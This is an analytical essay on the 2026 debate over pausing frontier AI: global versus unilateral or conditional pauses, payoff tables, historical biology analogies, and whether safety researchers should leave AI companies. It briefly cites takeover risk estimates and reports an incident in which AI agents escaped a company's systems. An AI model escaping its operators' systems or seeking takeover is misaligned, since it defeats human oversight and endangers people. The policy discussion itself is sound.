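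Carlsmith worries most that a slowdown could concentrate power. An agreement strong enough to restrain superpowers might put AI under the control of one project or a few governments. The surveillance needed to catch secret research on algorithms would be frightening in itself. Ramez Naam, the writer who criticised forecasts of AI progress, says Plan A violates at least the spirit of the US constitution's protections for speech and privacy. Plan A is designed to limit these dangers. For instance, several countries could shut down the world's AI computing, but none could shut down its rivals' computing without also shutting down its own. Even so, inspectors and limits on chips would give governments new powers.

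Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks much of this argument is about how powerful AI will become. Someone who expects AI to be an ordinary technology sees major downsides and no benefit in a slowdown, while someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 thinks every choice does some harm. He suggests that both sides agree now on events, such as unemployment above 25%, after which they would become more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the agreement, because governments and companies have ignored many earlier warning signs.

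### What waiting would cost

If safe superintelligence could cure most diseases, delaying it would cost lives. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Carlsmith describes an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that, for people alive today, only a fairly short delay is worthwhile. How long depends on how fast the risk from AI falls during the delay. Bostrom uses a higher annual death risk of 2.5%, based on an average of 40 more years of life. Carlsmith thinks that rate is too high.

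The table uses Greenblatt's revised figures to estimate the chance of reaching safe superintelligence, either at once or after ten years. The last column covers civilisation as a whole, using Carlsmith's rough estimate of a 0.1% annual risk of some other existential catastrophe. The second row starts from a 10% risk of takeover and reduces it by the same proportion as the first row.

| Takeover risk without and with delay | No delay | Person, 0.75% annual death risk | Person, 2.5% annual death risk | Civilisation |
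|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 19% | 55% | 75% | 63% | 80% |
| 10% and 4.2% | 90% | 89% | 74% | 95% |

At Greenblatt's level of risk, a ten-year delay is worthwhile even for people who care only about their own survival and accept Bostrom's death rate. At a 10% risk, the delay leaves them slightly worse off under the lower death rate and much worse off under the higher one. It still helps civilisation as a whole, so whether to delay depends on how much weight future generations deserve.

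The table is based on the assumptions that the slowdown works and that superintelligence would end all the other risks. If an agreement collapsed after five years, people would have suffered half the harm of the full delay for perhaps much less than half the safety. However, the first years of safety research may remove more risk than later ones, which would be a reason to prefer a short delay to a long one or none.

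### Two attempts to restrain biology

Biologists provide one of the fastest examples of successful restraint. In June 1973, scientists at a New Hampshire conference became concerned about new ways of joining DNA from different species. In July 1974, leading researchers asked colleagues around the world to postpone the riskiest experiments. As far as anyone knows, their colleagues did, even though it meant giving up a chance to make important discoveries first.

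The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety precautions, and in June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made following detailed rules a condition of its funding. The whole process took three years. Research in the field continued, and the United States approved genetically engineered insulin in 1982.

The failure happened in the same years. Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons in 1968. Countries began signing it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975, almost seven years after Britain proposed it. The Soviet Union signed, but around 1973 it began a huge secret programme that applied the new genetic methods to weapons. Carlsmith blames the treaty's lack of effective verification. A defector revealed much of the programme to Britain in 1989, and Russia admitted its existence in 1992.

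Scientists could pause quickly because there were few of them, they knew one another, and most depended on public funding. Frontier AI companies are also few, but they have far more money at stake, and their governments see a military advantage in continuing. In that respect, AI is closer to the weapons programme.

Limits on AI should be easier to verify than the ban on biological weapons was, at least at first. The Soviet Union could hide its weapons work in laboratories that looked civilian, whereas training a frontier model takes a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. But verification will get harder if better algorithms let developers train dangerous models on much less hardware.

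## Should companies and employees stop on their own?

In the autumn of 2026, people who largely agree about the dangers of AI argued over whether companies should stop training new models and whether employees should resign. Companies and employees can do this within days, while an agreement between governments takes years.

Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped to write *AI 2040*, started the argument with a post against what he called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition. It applies to companies, employees and countries that are "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) is both vital and difficult. According to SURA, as Alexander describes it:

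- Companies must stop, even if they expect the race to continue without them.
- Employees should quit, whether they work on capabilities or on alignment, and even if they think their employer is morally better than its competitors.
- Countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect others, such as China, to carry on.

Alexander wrote this definition to argue against SURA. He adds that it has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway", which many people who favour stopping would dispute.

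### Alexander's argument

Alexander sorts strategies into two groups. He uses "Plan A" for any attempt at a global pause, including the full shutdown that *AI 2040* calls Plan S. "Plan C" covers everything else, and mainly means a fallback in which safety-minded companies build up a lead over the others, pause together when AI is about to become really dangerous, and spend the lead on alignment. His argument, as Mowshowitz summarises it, runs roughly as follows:

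1. A global pause is the best outcome and people should work for it, but it probably won't happen.
2. Many of the futures that go well are therefore ones in which Plan C worked.
3. The two plans need different things. Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology for verifying an agreement. Plan C needs leading companies that take alignment seriously.
4. SURA tells those companies to stop and their most safety-minded staff to leave, so less careful people would be in charge at the critical moment.
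5. SURA therefore ruins the fallback for the sake of a plan that will probably fail.

He also believes that SURA makes Plan A itself less likely.

Suppose, for illustration, that Plan A has a 10% chance of happening and would end well 80% of the time, while Plan C would end well 50% of the time. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 53%. If SURA raised the chance of Plan A to 13%, it would still do more harm than good if it cut Plan C's success rate by more than about one percentage point, because Plan C is still the far more likely scenario. People who think Plan C is nearly hopeless have little to lose by weakening it. If they give it only a 10% success rate, SURA could cut that to 7.6%, a loss of almost a quarter, without lowering the overall chance of a good outcome.

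### Are the two plans rivals?

Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause may well fail and that the fallback matters, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he disagrees with him about how much the plans compete. He argues that informed politicians and safety-minded companies help both plans, though not equally. If every careful company and employee stopped at once, Plan C would suffer, but the effect of one more resignation or one company's pause is much less clear. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C on balance. Humanity as a whole should prepare for both outcomes, but that doesn't mean each person or group must.

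He also thinks that resignations obviously raise the alarm. Jacob Coxon's resignation drew calls for action from dozens of members of Congress within days and encouraged others to speak. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier and planned to write about his decision in more detail at some point. Later in the week Coxon resigned, Benton published *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026).

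This reply works best while SURA is a minority view. Alexander believes it has become the consensus among rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities from which AI companies have recruited many safety staff. If he is right, we should consider the effect of many people leaving, which could empty a safety team without getting much more press coverage than the first few departures. Mowshowitz denies that there is a consensus for focusing only on Plan A.

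### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies lead the field, and one is more careful than the other. The careful company wants only to avoid a catastrophe, so its score is the percentage chance that things go well. The rival is less worried and also wants to win. In this table of invented scores, the careful company's comes first:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful company pauses** | 90, 80 | 50, 85 |
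| **Careful company continues** | 70, 40 | 60, 60 |

The careful company gets its best outcome if both companies pause. Whatever its rival does, it does better by matching it. If the rival pauses, the chance that things go well is 90% if the careful company also pauses and 70% if it continues. If the rival continues, the chance is 60% if the careful company also continues and 50% if it pauses. The rival prefers to continue in either case, so if the careful company stops for good, the rival carries on and the chance falls from 60% to 50%, which is the result Alexander fears.

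Pausing can also be right whatever the rival does. Suppose competition makes both companies cut corners and the careful company's discoveries speed up its rival, so that a race between them scores 45. The careful company then does better by pausing even if the rival continues (50 against 45). People who think alignment is nearly impossible during a race, or that racing uses up time humanity needs, believe they are in this situation. In their view, stopping alone is safer as well as more principled.

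### A pause that can end

Alexander has often complained that people who object to a pause answer the wrong proposal. In his imaginary dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, a supporter of a mutual pause between the United States and China grows exasperated with an opponent who keeps attacking a unilateral one. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, makes a similar complaint about Alexander in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). He argues that Alexander attacks a weak version of stopping alone and admits this deep in the post Irving is criticizing.

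Irving defends a conditional pause. A frontier company would announce that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and would resume training if the pause didn't lead others to pause. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and later work with other companies and governments to strengthen it. During the pause, its researchers would move to alignment or products.

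This version avoids much of the damage that Alexander describes, because the company keeps its safety-minded staff and its customers. It also changes the rival's choice in the two-company game. The rival can no longer count on the 85 it would get from racing ahead alone, since the careful company will soon return. It would get 80 for joining the pause, but only a little above 60 for gaining a few weeks before the race resumes. The rival might therefore join a temporary pause even if it would have exploited a permanent one.

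A real company does not know its rival's scores, but it can estimate the chance *q* that the rival will join a pause. Stopping for good gives the careful company an expected score of 90*q* + 50(1 − *q*), which is better than the 60 from racing if *q* is above 25%. If the company would instead resume after a month should the rival not join, and losing that month would lower its score in the race from 60 to 58, a conditional pause is worth trying if *q* is above about 6%. Both thresholds would be higher if the company could also win a mutual pause through talks while it kept racing. A 10% chance of that would raise them to as much as 33% and 16%.

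The case for a conditional pause depends mainly on how little the company loses if nobody joins. OpenAI's brief training pause in August 2026 suggests the loss can be small, since the company still released its next model within weeks. But Anthropic saw no need to pause too, so the example gives less reason to expect a rival to follow. It is also an imperfect test of a conditional pause, because OpenAI seems to have paused mainly to fix its own safeguards.

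### What would everyone have to see?

A chief executive could instead promise to pause if every other company does, as some protesters have asked. Irving doesn't think this is an easier request, even though the company gives up nothing until the others act, because it would have to decide whether to pause using ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would respond. Companies seldom act on such evidence. They could all make the promise and then wait for each other.

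A conditional pause needs some of the same evidence. Rivals must be able to tell whether the first company has really stopped, and it must be able to tell whether they have. Both sides have to decide whether small experiments count as training, and how long a rival can go without pausing before that counts as a refusal. But the first company can see how others respond to a real pause, while a company that has only made a promise has to guess.

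Outsiders can see very little of this now. Benton warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, and has joined METR partly to help make independent checks possible. Some promises would be hard to check even with inspectors. Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November that a pause is "infeasible and undesirable", that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). His promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which nobody outside the company can observe.

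Antitrust law is another obstacle. Benton points out that companies could face liability if they agreed to restrain themselves together. That is a problem for Plan C, which relies on such an agreement, and for a joint promise. A company that decides by itself to stop faces less legal risk, because US antitrust law applies mainly to agreements between competitors, though openly inviting rivals to join it might still worry its lawyers.

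### How much lead is there to spend?

Under Plan C, the pause can last only as long as the lead. In the pseudonymous critique *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) describes Anthropic as following a version of this plan. In CA23's account, the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and will then pause and spend its lead on alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month.

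The leading American companies would have more time if they all paused together. Abu Baker (2026) argues in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* that they could slow down for a month without losing their lead over China. Another participant in the forum discussion compares scores on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on 23 October 2026, scored 162. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was the first model to exceed that score, on 23 April, so the gap between released models is about six months. The gap between the models that companies use internally could be larger or smaller.

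Even six months is short for a problem that researchers have not solved in many years. If AI made alignment research ten times faster, a six-month pause would be worth five years of ordinary research, and a one-month pause would be worth ten months. Lifland does not believe that people are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with help from AI. If he is right, Plan C would not allow enough time unless the companies accepted a considerable risk.

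He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. This is a conditional pause by a country, and it differs from SURA in having a plan in case it fails. A treaty could easily take longer to negotiate than a six-month lead would last, so the pause would probably have to produce a quick, temporary halt by both countries and leave the details for later.

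Nicholas Decker, who writes about economics, agrees with Alexander but for different reasons. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years. Safety-minded companies should therefore save their lead for a time when they need it to pay for costly precautions. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, and Decker expects a pause on today's models to look just as silly. He also thinks campaigners lose their influence over companies if they treat anyone who works at one as indecent. (The AI start-up Mechanize sponsored his post, but he says that his views are independent.)

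His advice to save the lead is sensible if companies can recognise when to use it, though a lead can shrink while they wait. His confidence about the three years is harder to accept. He argues that training new models takes too much computing power for a sudden takeoff, and that a hostile AI would have to evade other AIs for a long time. But METR found that progress at Anthropic had already sped up sharply, and the Hugging Face attack showed that AI agents can already escape from a company's systems.

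Decker's last point is also a problem for Plan C. He argues that people will never be certain they have solved alignment, because they would have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems. A pause that lasted until they were certain would never end. He thinks people will have to settle for alignment that is "solved enough", much as they settle for an imperfect understanding of one another. But Plan C would require a few companies to make that judgement within weeks or months, while their rivals were catching up.

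### Does Plan C repeat the logic of racing?

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin argues that Plan C is almost the same as racing to win. He says people who openly want America to dominate AI and people who support Plan C both think that powerful AI is dangerous, that they are the good guys, and that they should therefore build it before the bad guys do.

Buterin takes his moral test from Alexander's older essays. In one of them, Alexander distinguished symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work equally well for good and bad people, from asymmetric weapons, such as honest argument, which favour people who are right. Buterin considers Plan C symmetric, because researchers in any country could convince themselves that they are the careful ones. If every group followed the plan, they would all race. He sees Plan C as part of a shift among AI thinkers in the San Francisco Bay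 Area towards relying on a small coalition of trusted people instead of a large one.

The two strategies would differ once AI became really dangerous, because companies following Plan C would stop and those that simply wanted to win would continue. The objection is therefore strongest if the promised pause never comes. One reason to doubt that it will is that Anthropic dropped its formal commitment to pause in February 2026. A company that has spent years and billions of dollars getting ahead will also find it hard to give up its lead just as that lead becomes most valuable.

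*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply to Buterin. Alexander repeats that he would most like governments to agree on a mutual pause. His second choice is a pause arranged among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that they might fail to agree on one. If all bargaining fails, he does not see why people should press the better side to "unilaterally surrender". Similarly, he votes for Democrats as the lesser of two evils, though he dislikes both parties' conduct. He also would not ask Ukrainians to desert their army, a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs, or honest people to leave Twitter to the dishonest.

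These comparisons show why giving way can make things worse, but they leave out the possibility that the better side could itself cause the catastrophe. Ukraine does not risk killing everyone by defending itself, and a country can keep nuclear weapons for decades without using them, whereas Plan C ends with the release of a superintelligence.

Ben Pace offers analogies that include this danger. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government should reward them. But Mexico's government might be able to stop both groups, whereas no authority can yet stop AI companies in every country. Pace also describes an employee whose safety company decides to build a doomsday device because its people are more upright than a competitor's and slightly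 better at safety. This is a closer match, since the employee cannot stop either company and has to decide whether being slightly better is enough.

### Should safety staff leave?

Yoshua Bengio thinks employees who prioritize safety should leave. His letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), which Transformer published on 8 October, addresses the researchers he trained and those who trained on his work. He writes that he spent years playing down the danger because he loved the research. He does not condemn people who stay, and admits that they have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thinks safety work inside the companies does too little to slow the race, because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

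Bengio also rejects the reasons companies give for racing, because he thinks neither the United States, China, nor any company is ready to build AI safely. He recalls that in 1946 the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control, but the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. He wants people to join groups such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. Bengio has an obvious interest in recruiting, but his advice also takes less away from the field than SURA might, since people who move to LawZero keep working on safety.

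The best case for staying is that a few people inside a leading company may be able to affect its most dangerous decisions. They can object to a release, notice when a test has gone wrong, argue for more computing power for safety and threaten to resign. Andrew Freedman claims that more researchers would have left OpenAI without its August pause, which suggests that the threat has some force, but an employee can carry it out only once. Anthropic staff can also argue that their work supports a company that has influence over policy because of its commercial success and has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. CA23 lists both arguments in the company's favour but describes its strategy as deeply flawed.

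According to Benton, many safety researchers feel trapped. If they stop, "other, less conscientious people take their place", and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. How much harm stopping does depends on who replaces them. If a company can quickly hire someone just as careful and capable, a safety researcher's departure does little damage to Plan C. If it can't, the departure may weaken the company's safety work for months. A capabilities researcher who is hard to replace, by contrast, slows the company down by leaving. Bengio's case is therefore stronger for capabilities researchers than for most safety staff, although SURA gives both groups the same advice.

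Companies could provide better evidence about replacements by disclosing how long safety jobs stay empty and how much experience the new staff have. Safety staff's influence is harder to measure, but a useful record would show how often they recommended a delay or a costly safeguard, how often managers agreed, and what happened when agreeing meant falling behind a rival. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is only modest evidence for staying, because OpenAI could sell GPT-6 in the meantime. If managers usually overruled their safety teams when the stakes were high, the main argument for staying would fail.

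The public effect of leaving is easier to see, but Coxon is an unusual example. After four months at Anthropic he probably had little influence to lose, and his warning came just after a run of alarming incidents. A senior researcher gives up much more influence by leaving, and later resignations may get little attention. To test the effect of leaving fairly, researchers would need to follow many departures, including quiet ones, and look for effects on legislation, recruitment and company policy over the next year. They would also need to track what the leavers did next, since Benton's move to METR may prove useful even without news coverage.

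### Which disagreements are about facts?

Much of the dispute would disappear if everyone accepted the same payoff table. The scores depend on how hard alignment is, how long the lead will last and what rivals would do if one company stopped, and better evidence on each of these could bring people closer together. Plan C is most worth protecting if alignment is hard enough to need care but easy enough to finish within the lead. If alignment is easier than that, even careless companies might succeed, and if it needs decades of work, a few months of care will not help.

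Rivals' behaviour is the easiest of these to learn about, because a company could pause briefly and see who followed. A failed attempt would still be informative, though opponents would use it as evidence that pausing is pointless.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the scores. Bengio says no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. Someone who takes that literally may refuse to help build superintelligence even if refusing lowers the chance of a good outcome from 60% to 50%. Philosophers call this kind of view deontological, meaning that some acts are wrong whatever their results. Mowshowitz says he is not a deontologist, but he finds it hard to see how building something that might kill everyone could be anything but evil by deontological standards. Alexander thinks good people may take part in a dangerous race if their absence would make it more dangerous.

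Buterin's objection would still apply if people agreed about the odds. Even if one company were the safest, its staff would be risking the lives of billions of people who had not agreed to it. The staff could reply that a less careful company would put the same people at greater risk, also without their consent.

Nate Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, does not claim to know whether being able to build such a technology more safely than competitors makes it moral to do so. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater duty to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances". Alexander's ranking of outcomes also implies that a company following Plan C only as a fallback should be working hard for a global pause. By that standard, Amodei's description of a pause as undesirable is hard to defend, even for someone who thinks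 Anthropic's staff should stay.
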